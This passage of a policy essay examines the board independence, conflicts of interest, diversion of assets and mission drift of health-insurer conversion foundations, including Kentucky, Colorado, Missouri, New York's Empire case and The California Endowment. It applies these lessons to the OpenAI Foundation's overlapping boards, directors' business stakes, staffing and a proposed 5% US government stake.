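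Directors with no ties to the company are little use if its chief executive can remove them, and carefully nominated directors can still allow a colleague's conflict of interest. State governments can also threaten a board's independence, since a governor who appoints the directors may want the foundation's money for the state budget.

### Boards filled from the converted company

In the early conversions, the nonprofit's own trustees often wrote the plan for the new foundation, according to Garigan. Some foundations ended up with boards full of directors from the new for-profit company. Others had directors who knew nothing about making grants, spent lavishly on trustees' meetings and offices, or gave money to for-profit health companies. Garigan gives no count, so these may have been the worst cases rather than typical ones.

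One of her examples is Davies Medical Center, a small nonprofit hospital in San Francisco. Franklin Holding Corporation, the private foundation that owned the hospital, paid the salary of Gregory Monardo, who had succeeded his father in running the hospital. His pay rose from $312,000 in 1995 to $470,000 in 1997, while the hospital struggled against larger competitors. In 1998 the foundation sold the hospital to a health care company for $29 million and paid Monardo $3.5 million. Two of the hospital's trustees said they did not recall voting on the payment. He had also taken a $350,000 home loan from the foundation in 1988, although tax rules prohibit personal loans to a foundation's trustees.

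Monardo kept running the foundation after the sale. In 2001 it paid him $47,000 for four hours' work a week, or about $225 an hour. He also ran a second foundation that came out of the sale, which received grants from the first. Other grants went to causes in Texas, including the Junior League of San Antonio. San Antonio was the home city of a trustee who served on both foundations and had sat on the hospital's board when it was sold. Garigan calls this private inurement but does not report that any court agreed.

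The case most clearly fails the tests on pay and conflicts. The man who received the money ran the organisation that paid it, and the trustees who should have reviewed the payment could not remember doing so. A rule requiring disinterested trustees to vote on insiders' pay and record the vote would at least have shown who approved it. California's attorney general did not begin routinely reviewing sales of nonprofit hospitals until two years later.

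Fewer legislatures protected the foundations' independence than protected their money. By Garigan's count, 28 states had laws on health conversions in 2003. Twenty-two jurisdictions, including the District of Columbia, required a converting organisation to set money aside for charity, but only ten required the resulting foundation to be independent.

### California's executive search

The two foundations that came out of Blue Cross of California started with very different boards. A consortium of executive search firms helped find directors for The California Endowment, in a process Community Catalyst calls "extremely thorough". At the California HealthCare Foundation, former Blue Cross directors initially held a majority. The voting trust's terms favoured keeping that majority, so the Blue Cross association evidently worried more about outsiders controlling the shares than about insiders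 doing so.

A search firm can find good candidates whom neither the company nor the regulator knows. But it works for whoever hires it, and its job ends when the board is full, so hiring one does not settle who will choose the next directors. Using a search firm also did not prevent a dispute in California. In a commentary that Grantmakers In Health published in 2000, Gary Yates and Thomas David, who ran the California Wellness Foundation, recalled "prolonged acrimonious public wrangling" over the Blue Cross conversion, including the composition of the foundations' boards.

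### Kentucky's two candidates for each seat

Kentucky gave residents a permanent part in choosing directors. The Foundation for a Healthy Kentucky, which received the Anthem settlement, has 15 directors. The governor appoints two, and Anthem appoints one, who cannot be an Anthem employee. The board elects the other 12, seven to represent the state's supreme court districts and five from anywhere in the state.

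Any resident can nominate someone for an elected seat. A community advisory committee of 31 residents, which also advises the foundation, elects a smaller committee to sort through the nominations. The full committee then gives the board two candidates for each vacancy, and the board chooses between them. Sitting directors can therefore keep out a candidate they dislike, but they cannot elect anyone the committee has not put forward. The committee could also steer the choice by pairing its favourite with someone the board would never elect.

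Anthem's seat on the board is odd because the state had to sue Anthem to get the money. With one vote in 15, Anthem's appointee has little power over decisions but can hear what the foundation is planning. That could be awkward when the board discusses a grant to a group that campaigns against high premiums.

### Colorado's governor and the advisory committee

Colorado's consumer groups won an advisory committee at public hearings in 1998, when the insurance commissioner, Jack Ehnes, required the new Caring for Colorado Foundation to include one in its by-laws. Governor Bill Owens then asked the foundation's directors to change the by-laws so he could appoint directors without any community process. In July 1999 a new commissioner, William Kirven, approved the change without a hearing or public notice.

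The consumer groups protested, and Kirven agreed to hold a hearing on 1 September. Afterwards the groups, the governor's office and the foundation settled on new by-laws. A seven-member advisory committee proposes three people for each board vacancy, and the governor must appoint one of them. The governor can remove a director he has appointed only for cause, such as misconduct, while three quarters of the directors can remove a colleague without cause. The board must also hold at least one meeting a year at which the public can speak.

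The rule on removal protects directors as much as the shortlist does. A governor who could dismiss directors at will could keep replacing them from the committee's lists until he had a board he liked. A weakness of the settlement is that the board appoints the advisory committee that nominates future directors, so it could choose nominators who would favor agreeable colleagues.

Colorado's experience also shows that a by-law gives little protection when nobody defends it. An official approved the original committee after public hearings, but within about a year a new governor and a new commissioner had taken away its main job. The committee regained part of that job because the consumer groups were still watching and the foundation had not yet received Anthem's $155 million.

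### Missouri's rules

In Missouri, a trial judge rejected a revised settlement with the St. Louis Blue Cross plan partly because he thought the attorney general should have no part in choosing the foundation's directors or advisers. The state supreme court then ruled that the parties could settle without the trial court's approval, and the attorney general kept his role.

However, the attorney general had to appoint the board from a list drawn up by a nominating committee. He and the governor consulted consumer groups and appointed the committee's 13 members, who advertised in newspapers for candidates. According to *Building and Maintaining Strong Foundations* (2004), a handbook by Consumers Union and Community Catalyst for groups involved in conversions, the committee reviewed nearly 100 résumés, interviewed 50 people and proposed 35 for the 15 seats. Choosing from 35 names still gave him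 far more discretion than Colorado's governor has with three.

The nominating committee became the foundation's permanent advisory committee, and it now sends its nominations to the board rather than to a politician. Directors can serve up to two three-year terms, and a third of the seats come up each year. The by-laws also list subjects directors must know about, such as care for poor and uninsured people, and require the board as a whole to reflect the state's population. The committee has not automatically renominated directors after their first term, so the rules have affected who serves.

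The foundation's board must also follow the state's open meetings law, even when its committees discuss individual grant proposals. Directors worried at first that they could not speak frankly in front of applicants. The handbook reports that the response was later "overwhelmingly positive" and that the 30 or so public seats were often full.

Maine's attorney general chose the first board from names that an 18-member advisory committee put forward, and at least three directors must represent people without adequate health care. Kansas's attorney general made the Sunflower Foundation a supporting organisation, which is a charity legally tied to another body, in this case her own office. Local advocates feared that later politicians would use that tie to influence the foundation.

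### The standards in the 2004 handbook

Consumers Union and Community Catalyst had worked on conversions in more than forty states, and their handbook turns this experience into standards for new boards. The main ones on independence are:

- No director, officer or employee of the successor company should serve the foundation in any capacity.
- People from the old nonprofit may apply for seats, but they should get no priority, and nobody should promise them a seat or a job in advance.
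- A regulator may choose the first board from a committee's list, but public officials should have no continuing role.
- Directors should serve limited terms, which end at different times so that only a minority of the board changes at once.
- Directors should declare their own and their close relatives' ties to other organisations, stay out of any discussion of those organisations, and leave the room before a vote.
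- The foundation should not fund work that benefits the successor company, or promise the company that it will not fund its competitors.

By these standards, Kentucky and Colorado both give their governors too much power, although the handbook praises how Kentucky planned its foundation. It also warns against giving a board seat to every group that wants one. The median conversion foundation had 13 directors, and very large boards tend to leave the real decisions to a small executive committee. The handbook favors a board of workable size with a few consumer seats, plus a separate advisory committee. At least seven foundations had advisory committees by 2004.

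The handbook makes one exception that bears directly on OpenAI. If a foundation's endowment is mostly stock in the successor company, a foundation director or executive may join the company's board to look after the investment. The handbook still does not permit a company executive to sit on the foundation's board.

Yates and David objected to giving the public a continuing role. They supported close scrutiny before a conversion, and their foundation had twice given Consumers Union money for that work. But they thought that once a conversion foundation existed, its trustees should govern it as they would any other private foundation. California law did not distinguish charities created by conversions from other charities, and they worried that calling the assets "public" would encourage legislators to take them. Garigan answers that the public is in effect the donor, so it should have a voice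 in the foundation's mission and governance, much as a living donor would.

Yates and David are right that the law gave the public no special rights over their foundation. But a board that chooses its own successors answers to almost nobody, because an endowed foundation, unlike a company, can carry on for decades without pleasing shareholders, customers or anyone else. This is a good reason to have outsiders nominate board members, even if those outsiders are unelected and represent the public only loosely. Both sides would keep the foundation separate from the company.

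The evidence that these rules improve a board's conduct is weaker than the handbook suggests. It comes from interviews with staff, directors and community members connected with more than thirty foundations, and the staff and directors had an obvious interest in praising their own practices. Missouri's committee did replace some of the board, but new directors do not necessarily make better grants. A stronger test would compare insiders' pay, grants that help the former parent company, and how often directors withdraw from decisions at similar foundations with and without the rules.

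### The OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors

Unlike all of these bodies, the OpenAI Foundation is the company's parent. A health foundation had to keep the company out of its affairs, but the OpenAI Foundation is supposed to supervise the company, so it needs directors who understand the business and are willing to overrule it.

The OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors and appoint the board of OpenAI Group. The 2025 memorandum gives no outside committee a role in either choice. The table shows the Foundation's board after Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026. Most of the names come from the Foundation's announcements, Palazzolo and Muppidi (2025) and Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*. Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor who joined in January 2025, appears to hold the eleventh seat.

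| Foundation director | Main position or background | Role on OpenAI Group's board |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Chief executive of Sierra, an AI company | Chair |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Physician, former head of the Gates Foundation | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Director |
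| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Director |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Director |
| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of Nubank | Director |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Director |
| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University | Observer |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher and government adviser | Observer, no vote |

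Three of the eleven joined in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation announced in July that Vélez and Vince would join both boards, citing their experience running large institutions and their commitment to philanthropy. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked the appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Both explanations may be true, but bankers' experience is more obviously useful to a company preparing to sell shares than to a charity working on disease and AI safety.

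Christiano's appointment met the memorandum's requirement for another separate director. The three new members have reduced the share of directors who sit on both boards only from about 88% (seven of eight) to about 82% (nine of eleven).

A majority of the Foundation's board is six, so the two directors who do not sit on the company's board need support from at least four who do to carry a vote. If the Foundation considered removing the company's directors, nine of the eleven people voting would be deciding about their own seats or those of close colleagues. The handbook's rule on conflicts would be unworkable here, because if everyone on the company's board left the room whenever the Foundation discussed OpenAI Group, Kolter and Christiano would have to decide alone.

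A similar overlap arose in an earlier health case. In 2001 Regence, a group of Blue Cross plans in four northwestern states, proposed to "affiliate" with Health Care Service Corporation, which owned the Illinois and Texas plans. The companies denied that this was a merger, but the same 17 people would have controlled all three boards involved, and the Illinois side would have appointed most members of each. Regulators in Oregon and Washington concluded that control of the Regence plans would change. Regence withdrew a week before the public hearings were due to start.

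In the Regence case, one company would have appointed the majority on the others' boards. At OpenAI, the charity formally has power over the company, so the two attorneys general could accept the overlap between their boards and still describe the nonprofit as in control. The Regence case suggests examining who will actually vote instead of relying on such descriptions.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

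Christiano's appointment is the strongest evidence that the OpenAI Foundation wants some dissent on its board. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate" and said its governance was stronger with people who would challenge prevailing assumptions.

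In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

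*OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the appointment was more a public relations move than a real change, because it came during the uproar over the Hugging Face break-in. The timing is somewhat suspicious, but a company that only wanted to reassure people would have been unwise to pick someone who says publicly that its industry is failing to control a catastrophic risk.

Christiano also has a conflict of interest at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced AI models, where he remains a senior adviser. He has to recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government loses his advice on the work he knows best.

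Separate directors are better represented on the safety committee than on the full board. OpenAI's August 2024 announcement that Kolter had joined the committee listed Altman and Taylor among its members. By spring 2026, Longterm Wiki listed Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. If only Christiano has joined since, two of the five members have no seat on the company's board, and they need just one more vote for a majority.

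### Directors' stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI

Sharing a board with the company is only one kind of conflict. Some directors also have money in businesses that sell to OpenAI or work with it. The critics' report card lists several examples, based largely on documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit:

- Altman and D'Angelo hold shares in the chip maker Cerebras, as does OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Cerebras won its $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum.
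- Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion energy company, while OpenAI has been in talks to buy power from it.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which is one of OpenAI's official business partners.

Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI are together worth more than $2 billion, enough to matter even to a very rich man. If a power contract raised Helion's value by 10%, Altman's stake would gain about $170 million.

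A deal with a director's company can still be a good one. OpenAI needs huge amounts of computing power and electricity, few suppliers can provide them, and an investor who spotted those suppliers early may own part of several. The test is whether people with no stake in the deal checked the price and the alternatives. The company's audit committee could do that, but its independent members are also Foundation directors. If they miss something or go easy on a colleague, hardly anyone at the Foundation could review the decision without having already been involved in it.

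The Foundation's tax class weakens this further. Self-dealing rules forbid most transactions between private foundations and their insiders, even on fair terms, but they do not apply to public charities such as the OpenAI Foundation. The 2004 handbook recommended that conversion foundations write the private-foundation rules into their by-laws whatever their tax class. If the OpenAI Foundation did this, the rules would not automatically cover a contract between OpenAI Group and Cerebras, because the Foundation is not a party to it. The by-laws would have to extend the rules to companies that the Foundation controls.

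Conflicts can arise over grants too. Desmond-Hellmann was on the board of the drug company Pfizer when she became a director in March 2024, according to OpenAI, and the Foundation now plans to fund research on new uses for existing medicines. If she still has that seat, the usual remedy of leaving the room when a grant might benefit Pfizer would work well, since ten other directors could decide.

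### Who works for the Foundation

Staff matter because directors meet only occasionally, and between meetings the staff decide which proposals reach them. Three of the five senior staff whose appointments Taylor announced in March 2026 came from OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads work on AI resilience. Anna Makanju, formerly OpenAI's vice president of global impact, leads work with charities and civil society, and Jeff Arnold, an early member of OpenAI, is director of operations. The other two came from outside. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the life sciences programme, had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and Robert Kaiden, the chief financial officer, had worked at Deloitte and Twitter.

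Zaremba's position is the most sensitive of these. His programme is meant to fund independent testing of AI models and research into their safety, and some of that work could embarrass the company he helped to found. Hiring him is easy to defend because few people know as much about how these models are built. For a grant-maker in this field, whether someone still owns shares in the company matters more than whether they used to work there, but Taylor's announcement does not say whether Zaremba or the other two former OpenAI staff still do.

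The Foundation still had no executive director in mid-2026, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). An executive director from outside OpenAI would give the programme heads a superior with no history at the company. But the company's directors have a large majority on the board that would hire that person, set the salary and decide whether to renew the contract. OpenAI Group must also supply the Foundation with free staff and services, which saves it money, but people on the company's payroll are poorly placed to check the company's work.

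### The argument for a shared board

In public, OpenAI has mostly defended the link between the two organisations rather than the directors they share. Taylor argues that the charity gains as the company grows. This is a reason for the charity to own shares in the company, but not for the same people to run both.

A better argument for the overlap is that shared directors are the simplest way for an owner to stay informed and make sure its decisions are carried out. Parent companies commonly put their own directors on their subsidiaries' boards for this reason. A separate charity board that met a few times a year would depend on the company's managers for its knowledge of a technical business that changes every month. It might learn about a dangerous model only after the company had released it. The handbook's exception for foundations that hold stock rests on a similar idea.

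Critics reply that the same directors cannot serve both the Foundation and the company. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Catherine Bracy, who heads the nonprofit TechEquity, called it "a glorified corporate social responsibility program". In May 2026 the critics behind the report card wrote to California's attorney general that the board structure lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". The memorandum requires training in the directors' separate duties, but that is a weak remedy when they must also oversee the company's products, financing and possible stock market listing.

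OpenAI's own arrangements also weaken the argument about information. Kolter and Christiano can both observe the company's board meetings, and the Foundation could give other directors the same access without a vote at the company. It could also keep one or two shared directors to represent it on the company's board, as the handbook allows.

The Foundation could give separate directors a majority without replacing its whole board. If it kept eleven seats and replaced four of the nine shared directors with people who had no role at the company, six of the eleven would be separate. An outside nominating committee like Kentucky's could propose the four, making it harder for the existing directors to choose people they knew would agree with them.

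## Money diverted at the start and missions that drift later

In some states, politicians or company executives diverted a converted insurer's value to the treasury or to institutions of their choice before an independent foundation could receive it. Elsewhere the foundation got its money, but over the years its grants drifted from its original purpose. Diversion usually happens on a known date, and somebody can challenge it in court. Because drift builds up over hundreds of grants that may each look reasonable, people can disagree about whether it has happened at all.

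### How New York divided Empire's value

Empire Blue Cross and Blue Shield grew out of a plan that New York hospitals and civic leaders set up in 1934, when many hospitals were close to bankruptcy and many patients could not pay. The New York Court of Appeals' *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. State* (2005) describes Empire's task as linking people who needed care with hospitals that needed revenue. Empire paid no state or local taxes. Because it accepted every applicant, it kept the sicker customers while commercial insurers took the healthier ones. Between 1986 and 1995 it lost about $800 million and half its subscribers, and in 1993 the legislature gave it $100 million to keep it going.

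Empire's first conversion plan would have put all of the insurer's value into a foundation to make health care more available to New Yorkers. The state's insurance superintendent approved the plan in December 1999. The attorney general's office had worked on it for years to protect the charitable money, but thought state law still barred insurers like Empire from becoming for-profit. Empire therefore needed a new statute, which gave the legislature a say in where the money went.

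The hospitals' trade association and Local 1199, the main health workers' union, opposed the conversion. Their leaders feared that a for-profit Empire would focus more on its share price than on patients, according to Insurance Journal (2001). In June 2001 they reached a compromise in which Empire would set up its foundation and also lobby for $500 million for hospitals. The legislature still did not act. That August Empire's directors wrote to Governor George Pataki and two legislative leaders that $1 billion was waiting for a foundation and that only the politicians could settle how to divide its income. The directors suggested that if the politicians could not agree, they should create one or more foundations and let the foundations' boards decide.

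Pataki proposed a very different law on 24 January 2002, and the legislature passed it within a day. Garigan writes that the vote took place at 4:30 in the morning and that the public had no chance to read the bill or comment. The law classed 95% of Empire's stock as a "public asset" and 5% as a "charitable asset", although the superintendent and the attorney general had earlier treated all of it as charitable. A board of political appointees would pass the proceeds of the 95% to a state fund for health programmes. More than $700 million, about two thirds of Empire's expected value, would help hospitals and nursing homes recruit and keep workers over three years, mostly through higher pay. The union later endorsed Pataki for re-election, according to City Limits, a New York magazine.

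The remaining 5%, roughly $50 million, would endow a small foundation. Its board would have nine members, but only three could vote, one chosen by the governor and one by the leader of each legislative chamber. All three would have to approve every grant, so any one of these politicians could easily block a grant through their appointee.

### The lawsuit and the limits of a legislature's power

Consumers Union, several other organisations and some individual policyholders sued in August 2002. They argued that the state had taken a charity's property and that Empire's directors had abandoned their duty to its mission. On 20 June 2005 New York's highest court accepted that Consumers Union could sue, because the group bought its staff's insurance from Empire, but it dismissed every claim.

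Judge Susan Phillips Read reasoned for the majority that Empire had always existed both to finance hospitals and to make care affordable, so spending the money on public health programmes and health workers was "wholly consistent" with its history, as Insurance Journal reported. Her argument is more plausible than critics of the deal usually admit, because Empire's founders did want to rescue hospitals. But helping hospitals was only half of the original purpose, and the law set aside little for people who could not afford insurance.

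The statute itself declared that its use of the proceeds was "as near as may be" to Empire's original purposes, which is the standard a court applies under cy pres. In effect, the legislature took the money and decided for itself that doing so met the standard. The statute also replaced any conflicting duties of Empire's directors. In a partial dissent in *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. State*, Judge G.B. Smith called this a dangerous precedent because it left nobody to hold the directors to the charity's mission. The attorney general normally did that, but his office had to defend the statute in court.

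Horwitz and Fremont-Smith (2005), writing in The Milbank Quarterly, argued from centuries of common law that the legislature had no power to direct the proceeds. The English Crown could once choose a new use for a charitable gift if the donor had named no particular use or an illegal one, but American law never adopted this power. In *Opinion of the Justices* (1957), the justices of New Hampshire's Supreme Court quoted a standard legal summary, according to which the power "cannot be exercised even by the legislature". A legislature may write general rules for how courts apply cy pres, but a judge must decide where a particular charity's money goes.

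New York's law fits that description of a forbidden act quite well, since everyone involved understood that it applied only to Empire. Horwitz and Fremont-Smith also objected that the legislature had made itself the main beneficiary, and that the attorney general had defended the state instead of the public's interest in the charity. Their argument failed in New York but could still persuade a court in another state. Meanwhile, New York's legislators drew on their experience with Empire when HIP, another nonprofit insurer, wanted to convert. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Stop the Looting of Charitable Assets*, they tried to remove both the attorney general and the courts from the review of conversions.

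### The case for giving the money to an elected government

New York State had a real claim to the money, although James Fishman, a law professor, called what it did a heist in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Taking a Lesson From New York’s Billion-Dollar Blue Cross Heist* (2002). The state had exempted Empire from taxes for decades, taxpayers had paid to rescue it in 1993, and state rules had let it pay hospitals less than its competitors did. James C. Robinson observed, in a passage that Health Plan Law quotes, that a nonprofit "nominally belongs to everyone and really belongs to no one". The hospitals, the union, the patients' groups and the state could each point to some history to support its claim to a share.

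An elected government also answers to voters and can spend faster than a foundation. A foundation with $1.1 billion and a 5% payout would spend $55 million a year, part of it on staff and investment managers. At that rate, it would take almost 13 years to spend the $700 million that New York planned to use in three. Lance Lindblom, who ran the Nathan Cummings Foundation, told City Limits that conversion foundations were "a mixed bag", since some had funded bold work on access while others were content with medical research and academic papers.

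The weakness in this argument is that New York's decision received little democratic scrutiny. Voters could punish Pataki afterwards, but nobody could comment before the vote, and the public hearings of the 1990s had been about a completely different plan. A one-off windfall was also a poor way to fund pay rises, because they had to continue in the fourth year, after the windfall had run out, and the state or the hospitals would then have to find the money elsewhere.

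A foundation might also have done work that the state had reasons to avoid. About three million New Yorkers had no health insurance, and by one estimate half of them qualified for public programmes. State officials thought there was enough funding for the uninsured. But the state pays part of the bill for each person who enrols, so it has less reason than an outside charity to look for people who qualify but haven't enrolled. Robert Ross, then at The California Endowment, told City Limits that foundations could also plan beyond the next election.

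Robinson's *The curious conversion of Empire Blue Cross* describes how private charities and public programmes in New York competed for the proceeds, whereas in most states charities and the public had argued with a company about how much value it could keep. An attorney general is well placed to fight a company on a charity's behalf, but less so to fight the government they work for.

### Other states' treasuries, boards and medical schools

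The proceeds from the conversion of Virginia's Blue Cross insurer, Trigon Healthcare, went directly to the state rather than to a foundation. Once such money is in a general treasury, outsiders can hardly tell whether it paid for anything new, because a legislature can, for example, spend the windfall on clinics and cut its usual clinic budget by the same amount.

After Kentucky's attorney general won $45 million from Anthem, the state's legislature tried to take control of the money. HB 629, a bill introduced in early 2000, placed the money under government controls and created a state board to hold the proceeds of similar settlements in future. It also barred state officials, including the attorney general, from challenging its constitutionality. More than 40 groups campaigned for a veto, and the state's two leading newspapers supported them, but the governor signed the bill that April.

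The result was much better than the campaigners had feared. In September the governor appointed a committee of 34 people, including members of the consumer groups that had fought for the money, to design the foundation. A court approved the committee's by-laws early in 2001, and the Foundation for a Healthy Kentucky opened as a public charity. Legislators had given the state enough power to divert the money, but the governor used that power to set up something close to an ordinary conversion foundation. Kentuckians were fortunate, because little in the law as Garigan describes it would have stopped a less cooperative governor from diverting the money.

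Maryland's legislature reacted similarly when it expected $1 billion from the sale of CareFirst. The state had created a foundation in 1997 to receive such money, but in 2002 legislators amended the law to put the proceeds in a trust that they would control. The insurance commissioner then refused the sale, and the foundation, which had received only a few million dollars, announced it would close for lack of funds.

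In Wisconsin, the insurer itself chose the recipients. Garigan recounts that the state university's medical school and the Medical College of Wisconsin would share $250 million, which the insurer presented as a donation. A temporary foundation would hold the stock, sell it and pass on the cash, with no authority over how the schools used it. Consumers Union argued in *Plan Ignores Established Law* (2000) that the insurer had no right to donate assets that already belonged to the public, and that the money should continue to serve its historical purpose of affordable coverage.

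Connie O'Connell, the insurance commissioner, kept the two schools as recipients but required them to spend 35% of the money on public health, in collaboration with community organisations. On a total of $250 million, that would be $87.5 million, leaving $162.5 million for medical education and research. She argued that the schools could use the money efficiently because they already had staff, facilities and public oversight. The university's school alone trained about half the state's doctors, which gives her argument some force. But O'Connell also allowed a committee to change or abolish the 35% share by a two-thirds vote.

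Medical schools are closer to a health insurer's purpose than a state's general treasury is, but their work still differs from it. A new laboratory may eventually help patients everywhere without helping a Wisconsin family pay its premiums. An auditor would also need to check whether the schools did more public health work than they would have without the insurer's money, since they already did some. Confirming that 35% went to projects with "public health" in their titles would not show this.

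### The proposal to give the US government 5% of OpenAI

A comparable proposal for OpenAI emerged in July 2026. The company had suggested giving the US government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times story. Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share to a public fund. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* compares it to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays Alaskans a yearly dividend from oil wealth. OpenAI had first raised the idea with the White House more than a year earlier, and President Trump said it "could be a beautiful thing", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). The talks were still very early.

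Whether this would divert charitable money depends on where the government's shares came from. If OpenAI issued new shares, every shareholder's stake would lose about 5% of its value. The OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth perhaps $190 billion at the time, so the Foundation would lose roughly $9.5 billion. Microsoft and the other investors would lose value too, much as they all would if the company paid a new tax. If the Foundation supplied all the shares itself, it would lose the full $42.6 billion, more than a fifth of its stake, which would look a lot like New York's diversion.

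An Alaska-style fund would also serve a narrower public than the OpenAI Foundation, whose mission refers to all of humanity, because it would pay only Americans. Dividing $42.6 billion among about 340 million people would give each a single payment of about $125. If the fund instead paid out 4% a year, as a long-lasting fund might, each person would get about $5 a year. Contributions from the other AI companies, or a large rise in their value, would increase these sums, but at this size the fund would be more useful for giving people a symbolic share than for replacing lost wages.

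Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) raised a more serious objection. A government that owns shares in OpenAI has a financial interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model, and Washington had delayed one only days before the proposal became public. The sum is small beside a federal budget of about $7 trillion a year, so the money alone would probably not sway regulators. An annual dividend paid to voters might sway them, because holding back a profitable model could reduce it.

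### Measuring drift

Drift is much harder to document. The most useful figure comes from a survey that Garigan cites. In 2001, 18% of the 139 existing conversion foundations, about 25, made less than half their grants in health. Two made no health grants at all. The other 82% had kept health as their main subject, and most of the foundations were then less than ten years old.

The figure shows how far some foundations were from health, but not that they had drifted, since some may have had broader purposes from the start. A single year can also mislead, because one large grant to a school or museum could push a small foundation's health share below half. To measure drift, a researcher would have to classify the same foundations' grants in several years and compare them with their founding documents. The result would still depend on what counts as health. A grant for safer playgrounds could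 be classified either way, and a foundation that wanted to look faithful to its mission would count it as health.

### The California Endowment's wider idea of health

The California Endowment has faced this problem more publicly than any other conversion foundation. In its early years it concentrated on prevention and access to care. In April 2002 it announced a programme typical of that period, a five-year, $20 million effort to sign people up for health coverage. Los Angeles County had 1.7 million residents who qualified for public insurance but had not enrolled. Community organisations would get $9 million to find and enrol them, and $3 million would fund local policy and advocacy work.

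Two decades later, the California Endowment's stated goals included racial justice and what it calls "power-building", which means helping residents organise to influence local decisions. It had also supported the campaign around Proposition 47, a 2014 ballot measure that reduced the penalties for some drug and theft crimes. *Is California Well Endowed?* (Buckley 2023), a hostile column in the California Globe, describes all this as political activism paid for with health care money. The column also complains that the Endowment accepts no unsolicited proposals, so applicants need an invitation from its staff.

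Sarah Reyes, the Endowment's communications chief, replied that health is more than health care, because the places where people live, work, go to school and play also affect it. This is a respectable position, and the Endowment did not invent it to justify later grants. The California Wellness Foundation began a large programme against youth violence in 1992, its first year, and the Endowment's own first grants included voicemail for homeless people. This wider idea of health did, however, take up a much larger part of the Endowment's work later.

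Buckley relies heavily on a clause in the Endowment's articles of incorporation, under which "no substantial part" of its activities may be propaganda or attempts to influence legislation. The clause repeats a limit that federal tax law places on charities. It restricts how the Endowment may pursue its purpose, but it does not define health. The Endowment's communications around Proposition 47 were hardly a substantial part of its activities. They cost a little over $600,000, about a quarter of 1% of the roughly $230 million Buckley says the Endowment spends in a year.

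A better criticism is that Reyes's definition excludes almost nothing. Buckley jokes that crossing the street would count as health care, since it takes legs to walk and a hospital if a bus hits you. If every condition of life affects health, a board can justify any grant as serving its purpose. The Endowment could answer this by explaining, for each programme, how the work should improve health, for whom, and what evidence would persuade it to stop. Improving a school's drinking water would pass this test easily. Training tenants to lobby a city council might pass if they were seeking repairs to mouldy flats, but the link to health is weaker if the goal is political power in general.

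A second, easier check is where the money was spent. One of the few grants Buckley counts as direct health care went to a group in Portland, Oregon, that sends acupuncturists to disasters around the world. Unless the money paid for work in California, that grant fit a mission to serve Californians less well than a grant for organising parents in Fresno would.

Whether the Endowment has drifted therefore depends on what its work is compared with. Community organising is very different from the work of Blue Cross of California, which sold people affordable hospital cover. But the Endowment's own mission combines access to care with the health of all Californians, and organising is a shift from the first aim to the second. That seems closer to a reasoned reading of a broad mission than to a betrayal of it, though the shift has left the public with very little it could hold the board to.

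### Narrow, broad and reviewable purposes

The wording of a foundation's purpose determines how far its mission can drift. A narrow clause is easy to enforce because a court can see whether the foundation obeyed it, but it can also become useless. Empire's predecessor, for example, offered up to 21 days of hospital care a year. A foundation limited to paying for hospital stays would have had much less to do after the government created Medicare and Medicaid in 1965, and it would have needed a court's permission, under the cy pres doctrine, to do anything else.

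Broad clauses cause the opposite trouble, as The California Endowment shows. Loose wording can also leave two bodies working towards different ends. Maryland's law required the legislature to spend conversion money on improving "health status", while the foundation's job was to improve "access". When the insurance commissioner turned down the CareFirst sale, he noted that programmes to improve health status might not fix the access problems the sale could cause. An anti-smoking campaign, for example, could make Marylanders healthier on average without helping someone who had lost insurance because the new owner raised its price.

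A third approach is to set a fairly specific purpose and let someone revise it. Wisconsin's 35% share for public health worked this way, but the committee could remove it with enough votes, without showing that public health needs had fallen. A review at fixed intervals, in which the board must explain what has changed and an outside official must agree, would be harder to abuse. It would also help to define strictly who should benefit and leave the method more open. Defining the beneficiaries as "people in California who cannot get adequate care" would let a foundation move from clinics to insurance enrolment to housing repairs, provided it could show that the same people gained.

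### How close the OpenAI Foundation's programmes are to its purpose

OpenAI's stated mission has changed less than its critics sometimes suggest, but the changes matter. Its 2015 launch announcement set the goal of advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to make a financial return. The 2018 OpenAI Charter replaced this with ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and Taylor used almost the same words for the Foundation's mission in 2026. OpenAI's tax filing for 2023 still described building AI that "safely benefits humanity", free of the need for a financial return, but the filing for 2024 mentioned neither safety nor financial return.

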